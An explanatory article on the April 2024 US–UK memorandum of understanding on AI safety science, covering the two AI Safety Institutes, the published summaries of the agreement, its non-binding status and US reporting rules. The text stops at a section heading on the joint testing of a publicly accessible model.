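# The April 2024 US–UK memorandum of understanding on AI safety science

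## The two institutes and the signing in Washington

The US–UK memorandum of understanding on AI safety is an agreement between the two governments to test advanced AI models, study their risks and share what they learn. The US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the UK Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed it in Washington on 1 April 2024. A memorandum of understanding normally records intentions and creates no duties in international law. The work fell to each country's AI Safety Institute, a public body then about five months old. The British institute had begun testing models, while the American one was still setting itself up.

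### Frontier models and evaluations

The memorandum concerns the most capable AI systems. Officials call these frontier models, meaning the strongest general-purpose models of their time, so a model drops out of the category once stronger ones appear. Claude 3, a language model from the US company Anthropic, is a fair example from the months around the signing. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, described it as the most powerful language model then open to the public. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded that "frontier AI" is a contested term, and it gave its own institute a wider brief that included narrow, single-purpose systems if they could do serious harm.

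An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. For example, in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the UK AI Safety Institute reported testing a set of language models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% in two years.

That result shows that models had absorbed a good deal of microbiology, some of which could help a person make a weapon, but not that a novice with a chatbot could make one. The institute called question sets "broad but shallow" and planned to follow them with slower methods. In red-teaming, experts spend time trying to draw out a model's dangerous abilities or break its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare what people can do with a model and with existing tools such as a search engine. Agent evaluations test systems that can plan ahead and use tools such as a web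 browser.

The department said these evaluations were not pass/fail tests, and the institute wrote that it did not aim to label any system "safe". The argument for having governments run them was that hardly anyone outside the industry could. The department noted in November 2023 that most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, and that outsiders could not verify the results.

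### The summit at Bletchley Park

The UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The US, China and the EU were among the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's main text, which recognised that AI poses significant risks.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies discussed testing. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta; China did not take part. The chair's statement, published as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), recorded a shared view that frontier models need testing both before and after release. The governments also planned to work towards common test methods, explore staff secondments and share results with other countries where a model would be used. The statement outlined much of what Raimondo and Donelan signed five months later. Its wording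 was tentative (plan, explore, work towards), and it did not oblige companies to submit models.

Both governments used the occasion to announce institutes, the British a few days before the American. Donelan told a House of Lords committee in a letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), that the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced the British institute on 26 October. It formally launched on 2 November and was largely the Frontier AI Taskforce under a new name. Sunak and Donelan had announced the Taskforce, a government research team, that April.

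The American institute existed only as a plan. Raimondo (2023), in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, told the delegates that the United States would create an institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. She also committed her department to "a formal partnership" between that institute and the British one. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute would help develop standards for testing models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments in which researchers could run tests.

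The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed a partnership with the US institute as one of two "already" agreed, the other being with Singapore. At that point the US and UK had only a public commitment, with no signed text, and one of their two institutes had no director.

### What each institute amounted to in April 2024

The UK institute was part of Donelan's department. Two months before the signing, its chair, Ian Hogarth, counted 23 technical researchers and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year (Hogarth, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024). One of the newest recruits was Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By May, the technical team had passed 30, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Funding began with £100 million for the Taskforce, and the government had promised to maintain the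 Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed it. The institute also had priority access to the government's new supercomputers.

Testing had also started, but its extent is less clear. Hogarth reported in February that the institute had begun pre-deployment testing (testing models before their developers release them) with "leading AI companies", which he did not name. The Center for AI Safety, summarising reporting by Politico, said that only Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had given the institute access before a release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Both accounts describe testing as under way, but if Politico was right, Hogarth's plural "companies" overstated how many developers were taking part.

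There was far less to describe on the American side. In February 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* that Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, would be the institute's first director. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, became chief technology officer. VentureBeat wrote after the appointments that the government had disclosed few details of how the institute would work or who would pay for it. NIST itself had about 3,400 staff, a budget of just over $1.6 billion and a reputation for being underfunded.

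In March, Congress's spending bill for the 2024 fiscal year set aside "up to $10 million" to establish the institute. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, called this a down payment in the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. In a letter supporting the request, published by the Office of Senator Todd Young, senators had written that $10 million would pay for additional staff, faster work on testing environments, joint research and some coordination with industry. These are start-up costs. The institute could also draw on a consortium of about 200 companies and other organisations, but these were outside partners, not its own testers.

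TIME compared the two budgets, £100 million (about $125 million) for the British and $10 million for the Americans, and asked Donelan whether the Americans were contributing their share. She rejected the suggestion that they were not, arguing that the US institute could draw on expertise from across the federal government. The comparison is rough, because the British figure was the Taskforce's initial investment and the American figure came from a single year's spending bill. Donelan acknowledged, however, that the agreement would let the Americans "lean on us a little bit" while they established their institute, since the British one was "up and running and fully functioning".

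Neither institute could make a company hand over a model. The British department wrote in the founding paper that its institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. The institute's access depended on a pledge leading companies had made to the Taskforce earlier in 2023, and the department wrote only that the government would "seek" the same access for the institute.

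The US institute needed developers' consent to test their models. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI days before the summit, under which the Commerce Department was to have frontier developers disclose their safety measures and the red-teaming they had done. But the order did not require developers to let the government run its own tests. Anthropic and OpenAI consented to testing only in the late summer of 2024. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) described their agreements as covering new models before and after public release. NIST said the agreements built on the companies' earlier voluntary commitments to the White House. Two years later, The Next Web wrote that the institute's renamed successor still had no subpoena power and no means of compelling disclosure.

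### From the promise to the signature

There is little public record of the period between November and April. Early in 2024 Raimondo and Donelan spoke, and the U.S. Department of Commerce published a one-paragraph account, *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Secretary of State*. Its main subject was AI and copyright, but Raimondo also mentioned the recent launch of the US institute and looked forward to "continued partnership" with the British one. The readout does not mention a memorandum, so it shows little more than that the ministers were in touch about the institutes. The other visible steps were the February appointments and the March funding in the US, which mattered because the partnership needed an American partner with a director and a budget.

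Donelan then travelled to Washington, and the two ministers signed the memorandum on Monday 1 April. The partnership took effect immediately. Its stated plans, which included at least one joint test of a publicly available model, closely followed the Bletchley statement.

In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, Raimondo called the signing "the culmination of that commitment", referring to the one she had made at Bletchley. She expected it to bring a better understanding of AI systems, more robust evaluations and more rigorous guidance. She also wanted the two countries to keep their testing methods aligned. Her concerns leaned towards national security. In a joint interview with Donelan, published as Reuters' *US, Britain announce partnership on AI safety, testing*, she singled out bioterrorism and the use of AI in simulating nuclear war, and said there must be "zero tolerance"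 for such uses.

Donelan told Reuters that "time is of the essence" because developers were about to release a new set of models that she expected to be much more capable. She told the Financial Times, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported, that the arrangement was similar to the one between GCHQ and the NSA, the two countries' signals-intelligence agencies, and she took American willingness to sign as proof that Britain was "leading the way on AI safety". In her written statement to Parliament a fortnight later, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), she said the memorandum would let the institutes follow through on the Bletchley commitments and build "an interoperable programme of work", meaning tests and research that each side could use alongside its own.

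The two ministers had compatible interests. Almost all the leading AI companies were American, as TIME pointed out, so a British institute that wanted to test frontier models had good reason to work closely with Washington. The US institute could draw on the work of a British team that had already hired researchers and written tests.

Donelan's views on regulation help explain why the two governments agreed on testing rather than rules. Britain did not plan to legislate on frontier AI in the near term. "We don't think it would be right to rush to legislate," she told TIME, and said the UK differed on this point from the EU, which had just passed its AI Act. She argued that early laws could hold back a growing industry and that technical progress could soon make them obsolete. The opposition Labour Party disagreed. Its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, had said repeatedly that a Labour government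 would require companies to share their safety test results with the state.

Washington was somewhat more willing to impose duties, and GZERO Media's *The US, UK forge truce on AI* called the Americans "much more eager" to regulate than the British. But at Bletchley, Raimondo had described the US approach as voluntary measures coupled with reporting requirements. The British government wanted no new law, so it had no matching requirements to offer. It did have researchers, computing power and a set of company pledges. The two governments could therefore start pooling technical work immediately, without a new statute in either country. In the first days after the signing, GZERO observed that the governments had not said exactly how they would cooperate, beyond the plan for a joint test.

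## What the published documents say

Neither government appears to have published the memorandum itself, but several short official accounts of it are public. They agree on most points and differ on a few important ones. The fullest is the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a note of about 300 words that appeared on GOV.UK on 2 April, the day after the signing. Officials presented it as a summary of the memorandum's "key elements".

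The UK government's press release, *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024), and the U.S. Department of Commerce's, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, are nearly the same text, though each puts its own minister first. There are also Raimondo's remarks at the ceremony, Donelan's written statement to the UK Parliament on 16 April, and the UK AI Safety Institute's one-sentence *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. All of these come from the two departments that made the agreement, so where they match, they do not independently confirm one another.

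### What each clause would ask of someone

The list in the published summary begins with the institutes' general aim of developing "an interoperable programme of work" and a matching approach to safety research. That would mean planning research so that a test written by the British team also runs on American machines, and so that both institutes interpret scores the same way. They would have to compare their research plans, divide up the topics and agree on formats. The summary gives no criterion for when the programme would count as interoperable, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the institutes had achieved that aim.

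The first of five specific activities is a shared approach to evaluations that covers "methodologies, infrastructures and processes". To share methods, the two teams would have to agree on which tasks to set, how many attempts a model gets and how to score the answers. These choices change results. If one institute gave a model a web browser and twenty attempts at a hacking task, while the other allowed one attempt and no tools, they could easily report quite different abilities for the same model. Infrastructure is the software and machines that run the tests, so engineers at one institute would have to adopt the other's code or help write a common version. Processes are office routines, such as who asks a developer for access, who sees the raw results and when the developer hears about a problem. An outsider could look for common software and published methods, but would not see the routines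 unless somebody chose to describe them.

The institutes also intend to carry out "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". Staff would choose a model, agree on tests, run them and compare results. Because the model would already be public, developers would not have to share anything unreleased. This is the only clause that includes a number, and the easiest to check. However, the summary sets no deadline and does not commit the institutes to publishing the results, so they could fulfill this intention with a single exercise that they never disclose.

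The research clause has two purposes. The first is to add to international scientific knowledge of frontier models. Researchers could do this by writing papers together, and papers with authors from both institutes are easy to count. The second is "sociotechnical policy alignment on AI safety and security". Sociotechnical research studies a technology together with the people and organisations that use it, and policy alignment presumably means bringing the two governments' policies closer together. If so, researchers could not achieve it alone, because officials and ministers would have to change policy. It also seems hard to measure.

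The institutes would "explore personnel exchanges", which could be done in a meeting. An actual exchange would need a manager willing to lose a tester for some months, a host able to clear that person for sensitive work, and an agreement about pay. An outsider could probably find out whether anybody had moved, but if nobody had, that would not show that the institutes had failed to explore the idea.

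The last of the five is to share information "across the breadth of their activities", within the limits of national laws, regulations and contracts. Both the promise and its limits are very broad. The contractual limit matters because the institutes depended on developers' consent for access to unreleased models. If a company let the UK institute test a model on condition that it kept the results to itself, the contract would bar it from sharing them with the US institute. In practice, someone (most likely a lawyer) would have to review each item before it was shared. This is the hardest promise to check from outside, because sharing happens in private and a decision not to share leaves no public record.

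Two further clauses concern "the partners", which the summary does not define but which seems to mean the governments. The partners "remain committed, individually and jointly" to developing similar collaborations with other countries. This is diplomatic work, and it is fairly easy to check because governments usually announce such agreements. The word "individually" means either country could act on the clause by signing an agreement without the other.

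The partners also intend to work with other governments on international standards for safety testing and for the "development, deployment, and use" of frontier models. Officials and technical experts would have to draft text and argue for it in international meetings. Of all the clauses, this one affects companies most directly, because a standard for developing a model concerns its developer as well as its testers. But the partners intend only to work on standards, and the summary includes nothing about adopting them or asking companies to follow them.

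### How firm the verbs are

Most of the summary describes what the parties "intend" to do, which is ordinary wording in a non-binding document and does not show reluctance. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Collaborations to Advance Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2024), an agreement with the Commerce Department about evaluating AI models, also uses "intend" almost throughout. The two departments, which finished signing it that August, belonged to the same government and had no diplomatic reason to be guarded.

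"Explore" is weaker. Under the summary's wording, the institutes only "intend to" explore exchanges, so strictly a single conversation that ended in a decision against them would be enough. Claims Journal (2024) used still weaker wording, reporting that the two countries "are considering exploring" exchanges. In their own memorandum, the Departments of Energy and Commerce intended to "explore, identify, and launch" joint work, which includes starting it.

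Officials may be cautious about lending staff. The Energy and Commerce memorandum does not provide for any exchange of "manpower" and leaves each side in charge of its own staff. The British wording has also changed little since 2024. When the UK and Canada renewed their partnership in October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) still described the two countries as "exploring staff exchanges".

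"Remain committed" is probably a stronger statement of attitude than "intend", but it refers to a commitment the governments already had and doesn't tie them to any particular country or date. The summary uses "will", its firmest verb, only once, in the clause with the least content: the partners "will continue to identify and develop new opportunities for collaboration".

### Where the official accounts differ

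The table compares the accounts on the points where their wording diverges. A dash means that the document has nothing on the point.

| | UK government, published summary | UK government and U.S. Department of Commerce, press releases | Donelan to the UK Parliament | AI Safety Institute, announcement | Raimondo, remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | "explore personnel exchanges" | "expert personnel exchanges" at the top, "exploring" in the body | as in the summary | "enable expert talent transfers" | — |
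| Joint testing | at least one exercise, on a publicly accessible model | same | same | "jointly test advanced AI models" | — |
| Access to models | — | — | — | "share model access" | — |
| Information | within laws, regulations and contracts | "vital information" on capabilities and risks, with no stated limits | as in the summary | "research insights" | — |
| Other countries | partners "remain committed" | countries have "committed to develop similar partnerships" | institutes "will work with other countries" | — | more partnerships "will help create a global network" |
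| International standards | partners "intend to work with other governments" | — | institutes "will work together to develop" them | — | — |

Both press releases begin by stating that the institutes will develop shared capabilities through "expert personnel exchanges", but a few paragraphs later they state that the institutes are "exploring" these exchanges. The opening implies a promise that neither government had made, an exaggeration typical of press releases. More seriously, the releases omit the legal limits on sharing, which could decide whether the most valuable results ever reach the other side.

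Donelan's statement to Parliament repeats the five activities almost word for word, including "explore", but is firmer about standards. In the summary, the partners "intend" to work on standards with other governments. Donelan told Parliament that the two institutes "will" do this, both bilaterally and in existing forums such as the AI summit due in Seoul that May. She may have been paraphrasing freely, or the signed text may give the institutes this job. She also wrote that by 16 April the institutes were "already" working together to align their scientific approaches and build up sets of evaluations, which the earlier documents do not mention, but she gave no example.

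Raimondo's prepared remarks leave out almost all the detail and do not mention a joint test, staff exchanges or information sharing. She talked about a "global network" of government-backed scientific bodies that might include organisations other than safety institutes. That idea goes beyond the summary, where the partners want "linkages between countries", but she presented it as a forecast, with the words "we anticipate", and did not attribute it to the memorandum.

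The oddest phrase is the UK institute's "share model access", which appears in none of the other accounts and could mean several things. One institute might pass on access that a developer had given it, or both might approach a developer together. The phrase might also mean only that the two teams would test the same model, which would hardly count as sharing access if the model were publicly accessible.

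The last reading seems most likely, because the writer overstated two other clauses in the same sentence and could easily have overstated a third. "Explore personnel exchanges" became "enable expert talent transfers", and one test of a public model became joint testing of "advanced AI models". This is an inference from style, and only the signed text could settle the question.

Whether the memorandum contains a promise to share access matters because the British institute needed American developers' unreleased models. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report, the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release, then withdrew the request. That request went against the memorandum, at least in spirit, if the promise is in the text and the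 phrase about sharing access was not just a web editor's shorthand.

### The missing text

The UK government's web page for the memorandum contains only the summary and lists no updates since its publication on 2 April 2024. A full copy is not easy to find among parliamentary papers, British freedom-of-information releases or NIST's publications, though one may have been released in response to an American freedom-of-information request.

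Both governments have published similar agreements. Two months before the Washington signing, Donelan's department released the numbered paragraphs of the UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), a memorandum on access to computing power. The White House published the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the text of the wider technology agreement that the US and UK signed in September 2025. It is not clear why the text of the April 2024 memorandum was not published.

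The US State Department may have published the memorandum's text. Since October 2023 it has had to send Congress, and in most cases publish, the texts of "qualifying" non-binding instruments. *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that these are mainly arrangements with foreign governments or bodies that "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy. The department posts the texts in downloadable files sorted by month. The memorandum took effect in April 2024, so if officials decided that it qualified, its text should be in the files for that spring, unless an exemption applied, such as the one for classified information. They may well have decided that it did not qualify. The tests require judgement about, for example, how important an instrument is to relations with the other country and whether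 Congress or the public takes an interest in it.

The British government is unlikely to have listed a joint test that the Americans had not agreed to, so the summary is good evidence of what the memorandum contains. But a 300-word note of "key elements" may omit clauses that nobody considered key, so without the full text it is poor evidence of what the memorandum lacks.

The six-page Energy and Commerce memorandum shows how much a summary can omit. Besides listing joint activities, it names a coordinator on each side (for Commerce, Elizabeth Kelly of the US institute) and has them meet at least once a year. Each department pays its own costs. The agreement lapses after five years, and either side can leave on 30 days' notice. It also provides for marking sensitive information and negotiating further agreements to protect it, and gives Commerce the lead in asking companies for access to their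 models. A 300-word summary would keep the joint activities and omit most of the rest. The US–UK memorandum may have similar clauses or none of them, and its summary would look much the same either way.

A later British agreement shows why a government's summary may be an incomplete guide to a memorandum. In May 2026 the UK and Australia signed a memorandum on AI safety and security. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims, which are sharing information and expertise, joint research, and support for an international network of institutes. It doesn't mention staff exchanges, but the UK government's announcement of the same agreement includes the words "open the door to staff exchanges". Unless the UK announcement added something that isn't in the memorandum, a reader who relied on the Australian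 overview would wrongly conclude that the memorandum did not cover staff exchanges.

The US–UK summary gives no expiry date or notice period, but that means almost nothing, because summaries usually omit such details. A promise to give each other unreleased models would have been news, and ministers keen to present the signing as historic had every reason to announce it. Its absence from the summary, both press releases and both ministers' own words is therefore some evidence that the governments made no such promise. The evidence is not conclusive, since they would also have had a reason to keep quiet if the companies had not yet agreed.

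## What it means that the memorandum is non-binding

A treaty creates duties in international law. If one government breaks it, the other has a legal claim, even if no court can hear that claim. A memorandum normally gives neither government such a claim. If the US institute had refused to hold a joint test with the British one, the British government could have protested but could not have called the refusal unlawful. Whether an agreement is binding also affects how much legislators see, because both countries apply their strictest disclosure rules to binding agreements.

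### How governments mark the difference

In both countries, whether a memorandum is legally binding depends on whether the governments intended to bind themselves. British drafters show this intention through their choice of words. The Foreign Office's guidance on treaties and memoranda keeps "shall", "agree" and "enter into force" for treaties. In a memorandum, drafters write "will" and call the governments "participants" instead of "parties". The text of the 2025 technology deal that the White House published follows this convention and calls the two governments "Participants". The words "partners" and "intend" in the April 2024 summary also fit it.

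Drafters can also state outright that a document is not binding. In May 2025 the two governments announced the general terms of a trade deal and said that the document "does not constitute a legally binding agreement" (The White House, 2025). The summary of the AI memorandum has no such sentence, though the full text may.

American officials apply a broader test, which the State Department set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023). The parties must intend to be legally bound under international law, and the terms should normally be precise enough to judge whether each side has complied. A document called a memorandum of understanding can be a binding agreement, and so can one that a single agency signed on its own behalf.

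The AI memorandum's wording suggests that it is non-binding, although its subject would have suited a binding agreement. The regulation lists continuing scientific or technical cooperation, including the exchange of information, among its examples of arrangements significant enough to count. But it also gives a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as an example of one too vague to bind, and the memorandum's plan to "explore personnel exchanges" is not much firmer. The joint test is more specific, but the institutes only "intend" to hold it. Neither government has presented the memorandum as a treaty, so it is fairly safe to read it as non-binding, although that reading relies on a summary.

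### Scrutiny in Parliament

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires British ministers to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it, and lets the House of Commons delay ratification by voting against it. The Act covers only agreements that bind under international law, so Donelan had no duty to show Parliament the memorandum. She summarised it for members in a written statement on 16 April, two weeks after it took effect.

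Parliamentary committees have objected to this gap, most sharply over asylum policy. In April 2022 the British government used a memorandum for its plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. That October the House of Lords International Agreements Committee complained that this avoided the scrutiny a treaty would have received, even though the plan had serious consequences for people's rights. Ministers defended the memorandum as more flexible. After the Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful in November 2023, the government replaced the memorandum with a treaty, so the 2010 Act applied. In January 2024 the Lords voted that the government should not ratify the treaty until the promised safeguards were in place. The Lords can't block a treaty, but the vote formally recorded their objection before ratification.

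The committee's argument is much weaker when applied to the AI memorandum, which, judging by its summary, changes nobody's legal rights. But Parliament could not examine the AI memorandum as closely as the Rwanda one. Ministers had published the Rwanda memorandum in full, so the committee could go through it clause by clause.

### The American reporting rules

The US once had the same gap, and Congress has partly closed it. In US usage, a "treaty" is an agreement that the Senate has approved by a two-thirds vote. Presidents and agencies make most binding agreements without that vote, as executive agreements. Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 after a subcommittee discovered military aid and base agreements that Congress hadn't known about. The act required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of each executive agreement within 60 days after it took effect.

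For fifty years, the Case-Zablocki Act did not cover non-binding texts. Bradley (2024), in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, recalled an earlier study in which Bradley and fellow law professors Oona Hathaway and Jack Goldsmith had called this a potentially large loophole. The three had used freedom-of-information requests to obtain thousands of the government's background statements on agreements from 1989 to 2017, and found that reporting was often late and incomplete even for binding agreements.

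Congress amended the Act in December 2022, and the changes took effect in September 2023. If Raimondo and Donelan had signed their memorandum a year earlier, the Act would not have applied to it.

The amended Act covers only "qualifying" non-binding instruments, which must meet two conditions. First, the United States must negotiate, sign or carry out the instrument with a foreign government, an international organisation or another foreign body. Second, the instrument must either be reasonably likely to have a significant impact on US foreign policy or be the subject of a letter to the Secretary of State from the chair or ranking member (the minority party's leader) of either congressional foreign affairs committee.

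The Act exempts any instrument that rests on the legal authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. The Congressional Research Service notes that some legal scholars think this exemption removes many non-binding instruments from the reporting rules.

The agency that concludes a qualifying instrument must send the text to the State Department within 15 days. The department must report it to Congress by the end of the following month and, unless an exemption applies, publish it within about 120 days of its taking effect. For a qualifying memorandum that took effect on 1 April 2024, the deadlines were 16 April, 31 May and roughly the end of July.

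### Applying the test

The memorandum clearly meets the first part of the definition. The second part depends on whether the memorandum could have a significant impact on foreign policy, and the State Department's regulation gives seven factors for judging that. The Congressional Research Service's summary lists five of them, leaving out those on state laws and budgets. The table lists all seven alongside what is publicly known about the memorandum.

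| Factor | The AI memorandum |
|---|---|
| Importance to relations with another country, for example through a significant new initiative | The strongest point in favour: a new partnership between two new bodies, with a cabinet secretary's signature |
| Effect on the rights or responsibilities of people in the US | None in the summary; companies take part by choice |
| Effect on state laws | None apparent |
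| Effect on budgets | Staff time at least; the summary mentions no sum |
| Need for changes to US law | None apparent; information sharing stays within existing law |
| New commitment or risk for the whole nation | Weak, unless sharing findings about dangerous abilities counts as a risk |
| Interest to Congress or the public | Some: Congress had funded the US institute only weeks before, and the signing drew international press coverage |

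Two factors favour reporting the memorandum, and one could be enough. The regulation originally said that no single factor was decisive, but the State Department removed that line in December 2023. It explained in the Federal Register that the line was an error and that officials might have read it as requiring several factors at once. The regulation also allows a technical instrument to qualify if it matters enough to relations with the other country, so officials could not rule the memorandum out just because it was about test methods.

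There is a reasonable case that the memorandum did not qualify. The regulation contrasts a new initiative with "ongoing activities or cooperation", and an official could have described the memorandum as the paperwork for a partnership that Raimondo had announced in November. The regulation also exempts most documents that record the general outcomes of meetings between senior officials, but only if the government publishes them within 30 days. A 300-word summary on a British website would hardly satisfy that condition. On balance, the memorandum probably should have qualified, but the standard is loose enough that an official could have decided otherwise in good faith.

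The State Department shared the decision with the agency that negotiated the memorandum, presumably the Commerce Department. According to *Publication, Coordination, and Reporting of International Agreements* (2023), the Federal Register notice that introduced the regulation, the negotiating agency makes the first assessment of an instrument. A senior State Department official then approves a monthly list of the instruments that agencies and the department's own bureaus have put forward.

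### The search of the State Department's lists

The memorandum does not appear in the lists that the State Department reported on 30 April, 31 May, 28 June and 31 July 2024. The April list covered instruments from March, so the memorandum belonged in the May list. The June and July lists would have included it if it had been reported one or two months late.

These four lists do not prove that the department never reported the memorandum. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the new reporting system in *International Commitments* (2026). It found that the department had reported 311 agreements and instruments between October 2023 and March 2025. A quarter of the non-binding ones were late, and late reports of all kinds were an average of 2.3 monthly cycles behind. A memorandum three cycles late would have appeared at the end of August.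 To confirm that the department never reported it, one would have to check the lists from August 2024 onwards and the separate series in which the department publishes binding agreements.

GAO found that the department spreads texts and legal authorities over four web pages, with no way to search them by country, agency or subject. But GAO also estimated that the department had published essentially all the non-binding instruments that it reported and was required to publish, so if the memorandum was on a later list, its text is probably online.

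If the memorandum is on no list, Commerce may have judged it too minor to report, perhaps as technical cooperation between two scientific bodies, or may never have considered the question. The State Department asks agencies for instruments every month, but GAO found that it tells them to reply only if they have one. When an agency doesn't reply, its lawyers may have decided against reporting, or nobody may have checked. GAO concluded that the department "lacks reasonable assurance" that it identifies everything it should report.

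An exemption is less likely, even though Donelan's comparison with GCHQ and the NSA might suggest intelligence work. Exemptions depend on the legal authority behind an instrument, and Commerce is neither a defence nor an intelligence body. If the text includes classified or otherwise protected information, the department would have had to send it to Congress but would not have had to publish it, which could explain why it is missing from public lists. No public evidence shows which of these explanations is right.

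Under the regulation, failure to report the memorandum would not change its status. The failure would also be easy to correct, because a letter from the chair or ranking member of either committee makes an instrument reportable, however minor an agency thinks it. In April 2025 the ranking member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used this power to ask for the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States. The State Department included the diplomatic notes in its report the next month. Members of the public have a weaker right. Under the US Code, the department must supply unpublished qualifying instruments on request, unless they are classified or protected, but this helps only if the department holds the text and accepts that it qualifies.

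The gap looks odder because the State Department has reported another non-binding AI text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The United States drew up these guidelines for armed forces, and the Congressional Research Service lists them among the reported instruments under the slightly different name "Political Understanding". The defence exemption did not apply despite the military subject, presumably because the department based the declaration on the President's power to conduct diplomacy. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), 32 states had endorsed it by November 2023.

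A declaration that asks dozens of armed forces to change their conduct more plausibly affects foreign policy than a plan for two institutes to share tests, so the department may have been justified in treating them differently. But it has also reported memoranda with Poland and with Romania on countering foreign governments' manipulation of information, so it does not report only texts with many signatories. Reporting the declaration gave Congress and the public little new information because its text was already public, but reporting the AI memorandum would have given them some.

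### The case for non-binding agreements

Governments like non-binding instruments because they are quick and easy to change. In a 2025 submission to the International Law Commission, the UN body that develops international law, the United States praised their "flexibility" and their "minimal procedural or other requirements" where a government sees no need for legal rights and duties. This suits AI well, since Donelan expected stronger models soon. Both institutes were also new, and both changed their names in 2025, which might have required amending a binding text that named them.

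The time saved by making the memorandum non-binding is easy to overstate. Bradley cites a State Department count of 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989, so about 94% of binding US agreements in those years were made without a two-thirds Senate vote. An agency that wants to make an executive agreement must consult the State Department first, and the department aims to finish most consultations within 30 days. With Parliament's 21 sitting days included, a binding version might have taken the two governments a couple of months longer. The non-binding version took five months from Raimondo's promise at Bletchley to signature.

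Non-binding instruments also have the advantage of needing no new legislation, though a binding agreement needs none either if existing law already allows everything in it. The better argument for making this memorandum non-binding is that neither side yet knew what it could promise. A binding text would have needed precise duties for the US institute, which was still deciding what to do. Vague promises were reasonable at that stage, but that would not be a good reason for never making firmer ones.

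### The case against

Legislators' main complaint is that they cannot see what officials have promised. When Congress extended the reporting rules, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee argued that it had "increasingly less visibility" into the commitments officials were making for the country as non-binding instruments multiplied. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* gives the same reason for the change.

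The new rules show Congress far more than it saw before 2023, but they have not fully fixed the problem, because they depend on an agency recognising that its own agreement matters. Soon after the regulation came out, Bradley wrote that it looked like a good-faith effort to comply, but that non-binding agreements might need further reform. GAO's audit two years later suggests that they do, since it found late reports and no check on what agencies left out. Congress also learned little about legal authority from the reports it received, because the department had attached the same blanket statement to the non-binding instruments it reported.

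Advocates of arms control object that states can ignore a non-binding promise. When the United States proposed the military declaration, the Arms Control Association welcomed it as a positive signal but judged it too weak for the danger in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023). It noted that many states had called for a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

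The usual reply is that a weaker text governments will sign now is more useful than a stronger one still under negotiation. There is some support for this, since 32 states endorsed the declaration in under nine months. Non-binding texts can also influence governments even when no court can enforce them. The State Department's regulation gives the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 as its example of a document with only political or moral force. Dissidents in the Soviet bloc spent years holding their governments to its human rights provisions, which they could do only because they could read them. A memorandum that the public has not seen can't create the same pressure, so secrecy removes much of what might have made up for its lack of legal force.

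The last objection is that governments can easily drop these arrangements. Washington, for example, suspended the 2025 US–UK technology deal within months of signing it. BISI's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, an analysis by a British think tank, lists food standards and Britain's Online Safety Act among the sources of friction, and neither is about joint research. A government can usually leave a binding agreement too, but it normally has to give notice, which lets the other side plan or bargain. A non-binding text can also provide for notice, but a government that ignored the provision would face only political consequences.

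A binding AI memorandum would have changed less than these arguments suggest. It could have obliged the two governments to hold the joint test by a set date or to give each other notice before withdrawing. It could not have given either institute access to unreleased models, because the companies controlled that access. The clearest practical gain would have been disclosure, since both countries would normally have published a binding agreement in their treaty records.

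## Joint testing of a publicly accessible model

The institutes kept the memorandum's one measurable promise, a joint test of a "publicly accessible" model, within eight months. They tested a model from the American company Meta, and in July 2026 they jointly tested a Chinese model. Neither test's official write-up mentions the memorandum.

### What "publicly accessible" covers

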